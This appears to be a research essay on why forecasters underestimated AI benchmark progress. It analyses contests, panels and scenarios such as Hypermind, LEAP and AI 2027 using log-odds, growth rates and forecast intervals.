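A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, a score of 10% has −2.20, and a score of 90% has +2.20. Going from 1% to 10% is the same step in log-odds as going from 90% to 99%, because both multiply the odds by 11. If a program's log-odds rise by the same amount every year, its percentage score follows a logistic S-curve with a ceiling of 100%.

The table continues the first two figures, 6.9% and 12.7%, by three different rules and compares the results with the forecast.

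| Rule | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the same number of points each year | 18.5% | 24.3% | 30.1% |
| Add the same log-odds each year | 22.2% | 35.9% | 52.4% |
| Multiply by the same factor each year | 23.4% | 43.0% | 79.2% |
| The contestants' forecast | 21% | 31% | 52% |

The forecast for 2025 is almost exactly what equal steps in log-odds would give. We don't know how individual contestants reasoned, and some may have extrapolated in a straight line, but a forecaster trained to think in S-curves could have made much the same forecast.

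The forecasters' mistake was to expect too small a rise. They predicted that the log-odds of a right answer would rise by 0.67 in the first year, which roughly doubles the odds. Minerva's score of 50.3% was a rise of 2.61, which multiplies the odds by almost 14.

The timing of the error is also evidence against exponential growth bias. Someone who mistakes compound growth for steady growth is nearly right at first and falls further behind every year. The MATH forecast was already 1.94 too low in log-odds at its first deadline, in June 2022, and only slightly worse, at 2.15, a year later. The gap then widened. Barnett's (2021) Metaculus question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, resolved at 94.8% on 1 January 2025, about 3.3 above the contestants' curve for that date. But about three-fifths of that gap had already opened by the first deadline.

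The contestants also had no exponential growth to misjudge. The paper that introduced the test, *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021), reported seven results, all between 3.0% and 6.9%. The full GPT-3 scored 5.2%, slightly below a version of GPT-2 that was more than a thousand times smaller but had been trained on mathematics exercises.

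Straight-line thinking doesn't explain Cotra's error either. Her model assumed growth that compounded every year, and her forecast was too low because she chose too small a growth factor for algorithmic progress.

Straight-line thinking better explains one later forecast that was too low. In August 2025, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. The record was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) admits that he had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%. He is about right, since the rises are 0.71 and 0.81 in log-odds, while a rise from 10% to 12% is only 0.20. Underrating gains at low scores is close to the bias that psychologists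 measure, although Todd puts more of the blame on his doubt that AI would keep improving so fast.

### New methods

Google's results show how much of the jump on MATH came from methods that earlier scores could not have reflected. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) reports scores for PaLM, the general model from which Google built Minerva, and for Minerva with and without voting among its answers.

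| System | MATH score | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, the 2021 record | 6.9% | – |
| PaLM | 8.8% | 0.26 |
| Minerva: PaLM with further training on mathematical text | 33.6% | 1.66 |
| Minerva, choosing the commonest of 64 answers | 50.3% | 0.69 |

PaLM had 360 times as many parameters as GPT-2, which held the record, and would still have fallen short of the contestants' forecast of 12.7%. Nine-tenths of the gain came from the extra training and the voting. This split is rough, because GPT-2 had trained on mathematics exercises and PaLM had not, and because the extra training worked better in larger models. But even a version of Minerva with 8 billion parameters, about a twentieth as many as GPT-3, scored 25.4% with voting, twice the forecast.

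The evidence available in 2021 wrongly suggested that written reasoning would not help. Hendrycks and colleagues had found that models did worse on MATH when they wrote out a solution before answering. PaLM appears to have written out its steps too, so the technique seems to have helped little on this test until the model was also trained on a great deal of mathematics.

Hendrycks and colleagues also calculated how large a model would have to be to score 40% if nothing changed except size. They extended the scores in a straight line against the logarithm of model size and got about 10^35 parameters. Using log-odds, a better scale than percentages, with their smallest and largest GPT-2 models lowers this to about 10^19. A version of Minerva with 62 billion parameters later scored 43.4%. Even the lower estimate was about 200 million times too large, because both calculations assume that the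 methods stay the same.

Hendrycks and colleagues expected the methods to change. In their paper, a model with 0.1 billion parameters that had been trained on a collection of mathematics exercises did about as well as a model 130 times larger that had not. A contestant who read this could have guessed that somebody would train a far larger model on far more mathematical text.

General models were also improving faster than published scores showed. Nobody had published a comparable score for OpenAI's latest public model, davinci-002, so Lewkowycz and colleagues tested it under the same conditions as their own model, Minerva, and davinci-002 got 19.1%. If someone had tested davinci-002 and published the result before the deadline, the contestants' forecasts would probably have been too low even without Minerva.

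Scores on FrontierMath later made a similar jump. The best score was 2% until December 2024, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%. OpenAI had trained o3 by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reasoning that leads to right answers. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that the 24% score already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. The jump was 2.74 in log-odds, slightly larger than Minerva's.

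New methods appear often enough that forecasters can allow for them without knowing what they will be. The fact that nobody can extrapolate a method that does not exist yet therefore does not by itself excuse such misses. A forecaster who allows for the average amount of progress from new methods will be too low in years with a breakthrough and too high in years without one. Forecasts will be persistently too low because of new methods only if forecasters leave them out or if new methods start to arrive faster than before.

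### What the forecasters knew and expected

Some forecasters were working from an outdated record score. When the XPT's superforecasters first gave only a 5% chance to a MATH score above 55% in 2024, they had apparently not heard of Minerva, which had scored 50.3%. Going from there to 55% is a rise of only 0.19 in log-odds, less than a third of what the Hypermind contestants had expected in a single year.

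This cannot explain the original contest, which closed nine months before Google published Minerva. Even published results help little if forecasters don't combine them. In the summer of 2022, Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU in June 2023 was 72.5%. *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* calculates that a model as good as Minerva at science and as good as Chinchilla at everything else would already have scored 74.2%. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* points out that Hypermind's forecasters had a month longer than Steinhardt to look for such results.

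Habit may also have made forecasts too low. Superforecasters mostly earned their reputations on political questions, such as whether a government will fall or a war will start within the year, where little change is usually the right forecast. They gave the XPT's four AI results less than half the probability that the experts did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews Steinhardt's work and likewise concludes that Hypermind's generalists underestimated progress the most, while Steinhardt and Metaculus users were the best calibrated.

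But most Metaculus users are generalists too, so a general background cannot be the whole problem. The Hypermind contestants of 2021 forecast a large change, expecting the MATH score to rise more than sevenfold in four years, and the XPT's superforecasters greatly overestimated carbon capture. The superforecasters' habits also did not hurt them overall. Across all 38 resolved questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found a difference of only 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups of participants.

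A forecaster can also see that progress has sped up but doubt that the faster pace will last. Todd gives this as a big reason his early forecasts were too low. AI had been improving faster since 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether it would continue at the new pace or return to the old one, so he often chose a figure halfway between the two. Metaculus users may have had a similar doubt in 2021, when they added fifteen years to their predicted date for weakly general AI after the excitement over GPT-3.

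Such doubt is often wise, and on MATH it was right the next year. Between March 2021 and June 2022, the record had risen by 2.9 points a month. Steinhardt's group calculated that a straight line at that rate would reach about 85% by June 2023. But they had seen that scores on other tests often rise sharply at first and then more slowly. On one test, the best score rose from 67% to 86% within two months, then took another four months to pass 90%. So they assumed that progress on MATH would slow to 60% of its previous pace, which gave a forecast of 71%. The record turned out to be 69.6%, about 15 points below the straight line.

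The way Hypermind displayed its questions may also have lowered forecasts. One contestant recalled that the site plotted the current record, and suspected that this pulled uninformed forecasters down towards it. That is plausible, but it is one person's recollection, and nobody compared contestants who saw the plot with contestants who did not. Without the plot, some might have started from an older record.

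Finally, the contestants had very little data. The seven results for MATH came from two families of models and formed no trend over time. MMLU had a longer history, with scores rising from 32.4% for GPT-2 to 43.9% for GPT-3 and then 48.9% for UnifiedQA in October 2020. The contestants underestimated MMLU too, but in log-odds their error was less than a quarter of their error on MATH. This is what we would expect if more data helps, though two tests are weak evidence. With so little data, the contestants should also have given a wide range for MATH. Their range for the 2025 score was only about 40% to 60%, although the site's cap may have narrowed it.

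### Did the tests cause the pattern?

Perhaps the forecasters were reasonable but the tests were unusual. A research group that publishes a hard new benchmark invites others to improve the score, and often helps them do it. To that end, Hendrycks and colleagues set aside 7,500 of their 12,500 problems for training, and released over 100,000 exercises from Khan Academy, a free teaching website, and about five million more that they had generated by computer.

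*MathScale* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) went further by having GPT-3.5 pick out the topics in existing mathematics questions and write new questions that combined them. It then trained other models on two million of the resulting questions and answers, and tested them on ten sets of problems, including MATH. This is a legitimate way to teach a model mathematics, but it also concentrates effort on skills that benchmarks measure, and nobody produces practice questions on this scale for the many parts of a job that no benchmark covers.

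Results on GSM8K, a grade-school math test, show how much this attention matters. Before Minerva, researchers had already reached 74.4% on it using PaLM with voting. Minerva raised that only to 78.5%, a gain of 0.23 in log-odds, which is less than a tenth of its gain on MATH. Much of the MATH jump therefore came from applying a strong model and known techniques to that test for the first time.

If the record depends on somebody making a serious attempt, it will stay flat in some years and jump in others. In July 2022, Steinhardt's group estimated the chance of a year without significant progress on MATH. They counted six leading papers on language models since the start of 2019, or about 1.7 a year, and guessed that large projects on mathematics would appear at a rate of 1.1 a year. If both arrive at random, the chance of a year without a leading language-model paper is e^(−1.7), or 18%,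 and the chance of a year without a large mathematics project is e^(−1.1), or 33%. Allowing for the likelihood that a year without one would also lack the other, they put the chance of no significant progress by June 2023 at about 12%.

A system may also be less useful to people than its higher score suggests. MATH gives full marks for a right final answer even if the working is wrong, but a student who wants to learn the method needs correct working.

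Still, Minerva's improvement extended beyond MATH. Lewkowycz and colleagues assembled 272 new problems from university courses in subjects such as chemistry and special relativity. Earlier researchers could not have targeted this set because it did not exist. PaLM scored 7.1% on it, and Minerva, with voting, scored 30.8%. In log-odds, this gain is three-quarters of what the same changes produced on MATH. But the new problems also had answers that a computer could check, so they resembled MATH more than they resembled most scientific work.

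Later progress in mathematics is harder to attribute to developers targeting benchmarks. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions, which is a reason to be careful with o3's score. But no developer can train a model on the answers to problems that nobody has solved. Todd describes a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. OpenAI claimed a proof of one in September 2026. Mathematicians have not yet validated the proof, and doing so may take years. If it is correct, the researchers' date was nearly three decades too late, and benchmark targeting would not explain the error.

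### How much each explanation can carry

These explanations imply different patterns of error. Forecasters who don't know the latest record, stay close to the number shown on the screen, or habitually expect little change will guess too low whenever a score is rising. Straight-line thinking has the same effect when growth compounds. Scarce data and irregular breakthroughs make the result hard to predict, so forecasters who overlook them give intervals that are too narrow and should miss by guessing too high as well as too low.

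The larger sets of Metaculus questions look like the second pattern. In Dillon's sample, numerical forecasts were too low as often as they were too high, and far too few results fell in the middle of the forecast distribution. Overconfidence is enough to explain that. The benchmark forecasts tended to be too low, but this is partly because they predicted record scores, which cannot fall. When the record was 6.9%, a forecast of 12.7% could be at most 5.8 points too high, but it could be 87 points too low. Even an unbiased group with narrow intervals would have made its largest errors by forecasting too low.

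New methods, applied to a test that few people had seriously attempted, explain most of the 2022 forecast error on MATH. Minerva's extra training and voting added 2.35 to the log-odds, more than the entire error of 1.94. New methods explain less of the error on MMLU, where DeepMind set the record with a general model.

Not knowing about Minerva probably explains most of the superforecasters' error in the first stage of the XPT. It explains much less of the experts' error, because they were more likely to know Minerva's result and still gave only a 21.4% chance of a score as high as AI achieved. Political habits and the display of current scores may explain some of the remaining difference between generalists and experts, but there is no good way to separate their effects from that of generalists following AI less closely.

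Todd says that much of his error in 2025 came from doubting the recent acceleration. Such doubt is a poor explanation for the error on MATH in 2021, because there had been no acceleration to doubt. Researchers can work directly on a benchmark score but not on the price of chips, which could explain why the same Metaculus forecasters were too low on benchmarks and too high on chips and research papers.

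That leaves little for straight-line thinking to explain. It may have contributed where scores started at a few per cent, as Todd admits it did for him. But it cannot explain why forecasters overestimated computing hardware. Hardware has grown by a roughly constant factor for decades, so the bias should have shown up there more clearly than in any test score.

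## Did forecasts improve once the error was known?

By July 2022, followers of Steinhardt's contest knew that its forecasters had underestimated language models. If people can correct such an error, later forecasts should have been more accurate, with some too high and others too low. Some forecasts did improve. Steinhardt and Metaculus users predicted the next year's scores well, and a group of AI enthusiasts did well on most benchmarks in 2025. But broader panels of experts still guessed too low, and almost everyone underestimated how much AI companies would earn.

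### The contest's second year

In July 2022, less than three weeks after Google published Minerva, Steinhardt posted his own forecasts of the MATH and MMLU records for 30 June 2023. The MATH result fell at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result at his 66th, so he had expected slightly too much progress on MATH and too little on MMLU. Metaculus users gave similar but slightly more optimistic forecasts, which Steinhardt thought were a little better than his.

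He estimated the MATH score in two ways. Extending the recent trend at a slower pace gave 71%. He also listed possible improvements and guessed how many points each would add. A larger and better-trained model might add about 6 points. Developers could also train on more mathematical text, improve the model's written reasoning, or find a better way than voting to choose among its answers. He did not expect all of these to happen within a year, but he found it easy to imagine a total gain of 14 points, which would have raised the record to about 64%.

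The record rose by 19 points, to 69.6%, when OpenAI trained GPT-4 further on mathematics. Steinhardt credited about 8 of those points to training the model on its own correct solutions, a step the researchers had intended only to tidy the format of the answers. He had allowed for a gain of that size from better reasoning, but not from this method. He had forgotten that newer models usually train on more text as well as being larger, and that the next record holder could be worse than Minerva in some respect. OpenAI used less than a tenth as much mathematical text as Google had for Minerva, so the two oversights partly offset each other. OpenAI did find a better method than voting, worth about 10 points, but that method relied on training data that the contest's rules excluded.

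Hypermind's forecasters also did well on MATH, but they missed again on MMLU. Their median forecast was 72.5%, but GPT-4 scored 86.4%, far outside the range they considered likely. The error was 0.88 in log-odds, about twice their error on the same test a year earlier. They had less excuse this time, because Steinhardt had published his own forecast and called theirs too low four weeks before forecasting closed.

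Two scores are weak evidence of Steinhardt's skill, as he acknowledged, and results near the middle of a forecast could also mean that the forecast was too wide. He was less accurate when forecasting further ahead. His median forecast for the 2024 record on MATH was 80.7%, but the actual record by the end of that year was 94.8%. That was below his 95th percentile of 97.5%, but his median implied nearly four times as many wrong answers as there were.

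### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked the public to forecast what would happen by the end of the year. Most of the 421 respondents came through the site's newsletter and its posts on X, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The survey is therefore a good test of people who already expected rapid progress, though a poor guide to what forecasters in general believed.

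Epoch AI analysed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads:

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Share of 80% intervals that contained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench: hacking-competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
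| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% | 73% |

On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the starting code and a score of 1 matches human experts. The revenue figures are annualised, so they show what the companies would earn in a year at their current rate. Epoch AI first graded OSWorld at 66.3% and later raised this to 72.6%, so the share of intervals for that test may be based on the older figure.

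Across the five benchmarks, respondents' 80% intervals contained the result 81% of the time on average, which is very good calibration, although fewer than two in five respondents gave an interval. The median forecast was too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on Cybench and OSWorld. Some respondents had expected AI companies not to publicize high Cybench scores, because a system that wins hacking competitions would attract unwelcome attention.

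The median forecast for FrontierMath was accurate partly by luck. People who answered before OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24% were about 30 points too low, and people who answered afterwards were about 10 points too high, so the errors nearly cancelled in the combined median. The later group's error was still much smaller.

Respondents did worse on questions that weren't about benchmarks. Their starting figure for revenue was out of date, since the companies were earning about $6.4 billion a year by the end of 2024, not $4.7 billion. Even from the correct figure, the doubling or tripling that many respondents expected would have brought revenue to at most $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew 4.8 times. Respondents overestimated the rise in public concern about technology, expecting it to rise about fivefold when it rose by roughly half.

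The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise, 65% for the rating of models' ability to act on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three rose. If the questions were independent and these probabilities were accurate, all three ratings would rise about 12% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that respondents expected too little change. On weapons, many respondents had doubted that a model could give useful help to someone with only basic training.

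### The LEAP panel

In the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the XPT, began a larger project called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP regularly collects forecasts from AI scientists, people in the industry, economists and policy researchers, as well as 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that experts disagreed widely, but that the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of what AI company leaders were warning about.

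Many of LEAP's questions concern the end of 2026. Until a deadline arrives, a record score can show that a forecast was too low but not that it was too high, because someone may still beat the record. An early review will therefore find a higher proportion of underestimates than a complete one.

Benjamin Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, concluded in an October 2026 review that almost everyone had underestimated AI over the previous 18 months, superforecasters and the public most of all. The review is one participant's account, and he chose which questions to discuss. His conclusion also fits a case he had been making since March 2025, when he argued that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility. But he does report his own mistakes. Three of his five formal forecasts were within his stated ranges, and the other two were much too low.

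One of those misses, his 32% on FrontierMath, is too large to be explained by early grading. The record passed that figure a year early, and most of the panel had expected even less. He had also forecast 97% for 2030, but the record was already 94% in September 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) explains that a revision in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems, so the 94% is not strictly comparable with earlier scores. But AI systems had already beaten the 32% forecast on the original problems.

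The panel's forecasts were also too low for LiveCodeBench Pro, a collection of competitive programming problems. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hardest problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 (*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*). Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. Todd gives a higher score of 53% by the end of 2025 but does not name the set of problems. The site changes its problems over time, so the two scores may come from different sets.

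A reader of the Institute's post pointed out that the set used for the question had only 15 problems. A score of 33% is five right answers, and 53% would be eight. Earlier models had each solved at most one problem but had solved three between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total. Either score is well above the forecast for 2026, but each problem is worth almost 7 points, so we cannot measure the error precisely.

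#### The 80% time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a programming task can be before a system starts to fail. It records how long skilled people take to do each task, then gives the same tasks to an AI system. As Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, explains, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. We can write the curve as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the time a person needs, p(t) is the system's chance of success, and b determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is h. The 80% horizon is the length at which p(t) is 80%, which works out as h × (1/4)^(1/b). If b is 1, it is a quarter of the 50% horizon. It is a measure of task difficulty, and does not mean that the system works for that long.

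The 50% and 80% horizons can differ greatly. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the 50% horizon was about 16 hours and the 80% horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes. Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the 16-hour figure alarmed people even though a system that fails half the time is unreliable.

When LEAP asked about the 80% horizon in April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median forecasts for the end of the year as 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. METR published the Mythos result on 8 May, before the survey closed. The result was above the public's median forecast and close to the other two, with more than seven months of the year left. Todd had forecast 6 hours, and in October he thought that forecast was on track.

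LEAP's revenue forecasts were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that they had reached $100 billion by July. His own median forecast, $225 billion for the leading AI companies, may prove too high. Most forecasters expected little visible effect on jobs and national income by this time, and he thinks they were right.

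### Unsolved problems in mathematics

The largest apparent error is in the December 2024 survey of AI researchers, which gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem. LEAP's experts were more optimistic in 2025, when, Murphy and colleagues report, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. If the chance is the same each year until it happens, that is about 6% a year, which reaches 50% by about 2037. The 17-year gap between the two dates does not show how far experts moved their forecasts, because LEAP asked different people and also counted substantial help.

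Neither forecast counts as a miss until mathematicians validate OpenAI's claimed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. If the proof is right, Todd's own estimate of a 7% chance by December 2027 will also look much too low. He had expected a wider gap between AI's ability to solve hard problems with known answers and its ability to have new ideas. He names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few people who foresaw such progress. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

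### AI 2027

Kokotajlo and his co-authors overestimated AI progress in the first year of their forecast. Their April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, described AI taking over programming and then AI research during 2027. In February 2026 they assessed its early predictions in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, which put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, an event the scenario placed 21 months after publication would take about 32 months.

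The predictions were wrong in both directions. In the scenario, AI scored 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. The leading company was predicted to be worth $500 billion in June 2025, and OpenAI reached that valuation in October. But OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted.

The 65% figure also depends on how the authors combined the predictions. They averaged within categories first, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Treating every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% or a median of 84%. Progress on METR's 80% horizon matched the pace in the authors' original model, but was only 66% of the pace shown on the graph published with the scenario. The authors later found that they had drawn that graph incorrectly. Someone grading the scenario could therefore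 have reported that AI was close to schedule or a third behind.

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead raised the estimate to between 70% and 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and Kokotajlo used 75%. Part of the increase may come from their having dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions from the list, including the SWE-bench prediction that had gone badly. Their largest error was about how important the public would consider AI. They had also expected better security at AI companies and more central control of AI in China than there was.

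The scenario was not the authors' median forecast. In remarks quoted in The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, Kokotajlo explained that the group already expected dates later than 2027 when it published. A pace of 65% or 75% shows that the scenario was too fast, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the authors' own forecasts were too fast.

Three months after the August update, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they had erred in the other direction. METR had studied how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic. It estimated that progress there was about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI had caused most of the increase. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, a level reached five months earlier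 than in *AI 2027*. In August, even the most optimistic version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November.

Other specialists were surprised too. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year. But the acceleration estimate is uncertain and comes from one company, Anthropic, which withheld some of the supporting evidence from publication. Economists who examined the same acceleration found that higher spending could explain much of it. The estimate is a reason to doubt the August forecast, but it is not yet firm enough to judge the forecast by.

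### Company leaders

Some executives have predicted faster progress than any of these groups. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks three of their forecasts for 2025 as missed: Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of the year, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce. The site has graded only five forecasts, chosen because they were among the loudest, so the success rate of one in five cannot represent executives in general.

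Whether Altman's forecast came true is debatable, because it depends on how many people must use agents before they count as having "joined the workforce". Coding agents were doing real work in 2025, while agents for shopping and browsing found few users. *AI 2027* had predicted much the same division, and its authors graded that prediction as correct.

Todd is kinder to the executives, and thinks a reader who took their six-month predictions to mean six to 18 months would have done well. His rule and the Ledger's verdicts can both be right, since a prediction that comes true a year late still missed its date. A newer claim is a test of his rule. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Amodei said AI was six to 12 months away from handling most software engineering from start to finish. By Todd's rule, that could take until July 2027.

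### Real research tasks

Ramez Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that forecasters can predict benchmarks correctly and still badly overestimate what AI can do. In autumn 2026 OpenAI and Google published figures on how often their models succeeded at tasks set by their own staff. Naam estimates that Google's models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks about nine minutes long, and OpenAI's on tasks about 16 minutes long. The OpenAI estimate already includes his upward adjustment for unclear or impossible tasks.

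He compared these with the horizons that people infer from a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The inferred horizons, roughly six to nine hours, were 41 times as long as Google's and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. The figures in *AI 2027* were more than 100 times too long. The gap also widened between June and October, because OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly than projected.

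Some of the gap exists because the horizons measure different things. METR times skilled programmers who are not specialists in the task, and a specialist might finish up to ten times faster. Dividing the gap by ten still leaves a factor of three or four. METR's tasks are also tidier than real work. Witkin notes that a computer can score them automatically, they involve no other agents, and few have penalties for mistakes.

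The slow growth is harder to interpret because staff choose which tasks to give an AI system, and they may choose harder ones as it improves. The success rate for ten-minute tasks could then stay flat even as the system gets better. Revenue is also a problem for Naam's argument, since customers were paying far more for AI than almost anyone had forecast. They may be buying many short tasks, which would fit his figures but would also mean that a system with a short horizon can be useful.

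Naam's comparison suggests that people who turn a benchmark forecast into a date for automated research need to allow for a gap of unknown size, as *AI 2027* had warned. It does not show that forecasts of METR's own measure were too high, and LEAP's forecasts of that measure were probably too low.

### Did forecasters learn, or did the forecasters change?

The AI Digest respondents predicted benchmarks far better than the Hypermind contestants of 2021 had, but they were different people who already expected fast progress, so their success does not show that anyone corrected a mistake. Showing that would require forecasts from the same people before and after they learned of the error.

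Steinhardt is the clearest example of improvement. In 2021 he was astonished by a forecast of 52% on MATH by 2025, but the forecast he made a year later for 2023 almost exactly matched the actual score of 69.6%. He had changed his method as well as his expectations, writing down a full probability distribution with reasons instead of relying on an impression. Hypermind's forecasters repeated their error on MMLU after reading about the first one, though the pool of forecasters may have changed from year to year.

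Superforecasters have come to expect faster AI progress. LEAP asked its panel twice, nine months apart, how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale where 8 is comparable to electricity. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. By spring 2026, superforecasters expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2028, while experts expected it two years later. In the XPT, superforecasters had expected slower progress than experts. Their views are now similar to the experts', but LEAP's experts also underestimated progress on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro.

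Even close observers sometimes adjust too little. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that two new models in late 2025 were well above its author's expectations, and that the next one was above them again. A calibrated forecaster can easily be surprised twice in a row, but a long run of surprises in the same direction would mean that each revision had been too small.

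For benchmark scores, the bias has shrunk or disappeared among people who follow AI closely and make careful forecasts a year ahead, but it was still present in LEAP's wider panel of experts at the end of 2025. It has been most persistent for revenue. Superforecasters and the enthusiasts in the AI Digest survey underestimated revenue, and *AI 2027* eventually did too. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

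## How wide should an interval be when growth is fast?

An interval for a fast-growing quantity should usually be much wider than people expect and reach further above the median than below it. People who set intervals by intuition tend to make them too narrow, even when forecasting next month's weather. In the AI Digest survey for 2025, respondents' intervals were wide enough on average for benchmark scores but too narrow for revenue. For a quantity that has grown fast and unevenly for six years, a standard formula gives a 90% interval for five years ahead that runs from a seventeenth of the median to 17 times it.

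### Measuring errors as factors

When a quantity grows by a factor each year, forecasts of it also tend to be off by a factor. The AI Digest respondents' median forecast for revenue was $16 billion. Suppose a respondent with that forecast thought she could be wrong by a factor of two either way. Her interval would run from $8 billion to $32 billion, which is symmetrical in logarithms but in dollars extends twice as far above the forecast as below it. If she had allowed $8 billion either way, her interval would have stopped at $24 billion and missed the result of $30.4 billion.

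A forecaster should set the median and the interval for the logarithm of the quantity, then convert them back. This conversion preserves the median and other percentiles, but not the average. If the natural logarithm follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the average outcome is e^(σ²/2) times the median, or 1.65 times the median when σ is 1. Someone planning a budget may need the average, which is higher.

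For a percentage score, log-odds serve the same purpose, and an interval that extends equally each way in log-odds has its longer side above a low median or below a high one. The Hypermind contestants' median forecast for MATH in 2022 was 12.7%. An interval of 2 each way in log-odds runs from 1.9% to 51.8%, which is 11 points below the median and 39 above. The AI Digest median for SWE-bench Verified was 88%, and an interval of 1 each way in log-odds runs from 73% to 95%.

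Forecasts of records need another adjustment because a record cannot fall. The MATH record was already 6.9%, so a forecaster should move all the probability below 6.9% to 6.9% itself, where it represents the chance that nobody beats the record. If the interval from 1.9% to 51.8% is a 90% interval from a normal distribution in log-odds, that chance is 29%. A forecaster who thinks 29% is too high or too low can then change it directly.

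### Doubt about the growth rate

Using a log scale gives the interval the right shape, but its width depends on how well the forecaster knows the growth rate. Estimates of that rate vary for METR's time horizon. In January 2026 METR estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months over 2019–2025, and every 89 days since 2024. In June 2026 Anthropic put the doubling time at roughly four months. The table projects the horizon forward at each rate to show how much the difference matters.

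| Doubling time | Date of estimate | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | January 2026 | 3.3 times | 11 times |
| 4 months | June 2026 | 8 times | 64 times |
| 89 days | January 2026 | 17 times | 295 times |

After one year, the forecast using the fastest growth rate is about five times the forecast using the slowest, and after two years it is about 27 times. Errors in the growth rate compound, so doubling the length of the forecast squares the ratio between the two. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about three hours in May 2026. If it grew at these rates for two years, it would reach 33, 198 or 913 hours. At 40 hours a week, that is less than one week, five weeks or about five months of work.

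These estimates use overlapping data from different periods, so they are not independent measurements of one fixed rate. The two from METR differ mainly because progress sped up. A forecaster choosing between them is judging whether the recent pace will last. METR corrected its analysis in March 2026, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%, so the 89-day figure may be slightly too short.

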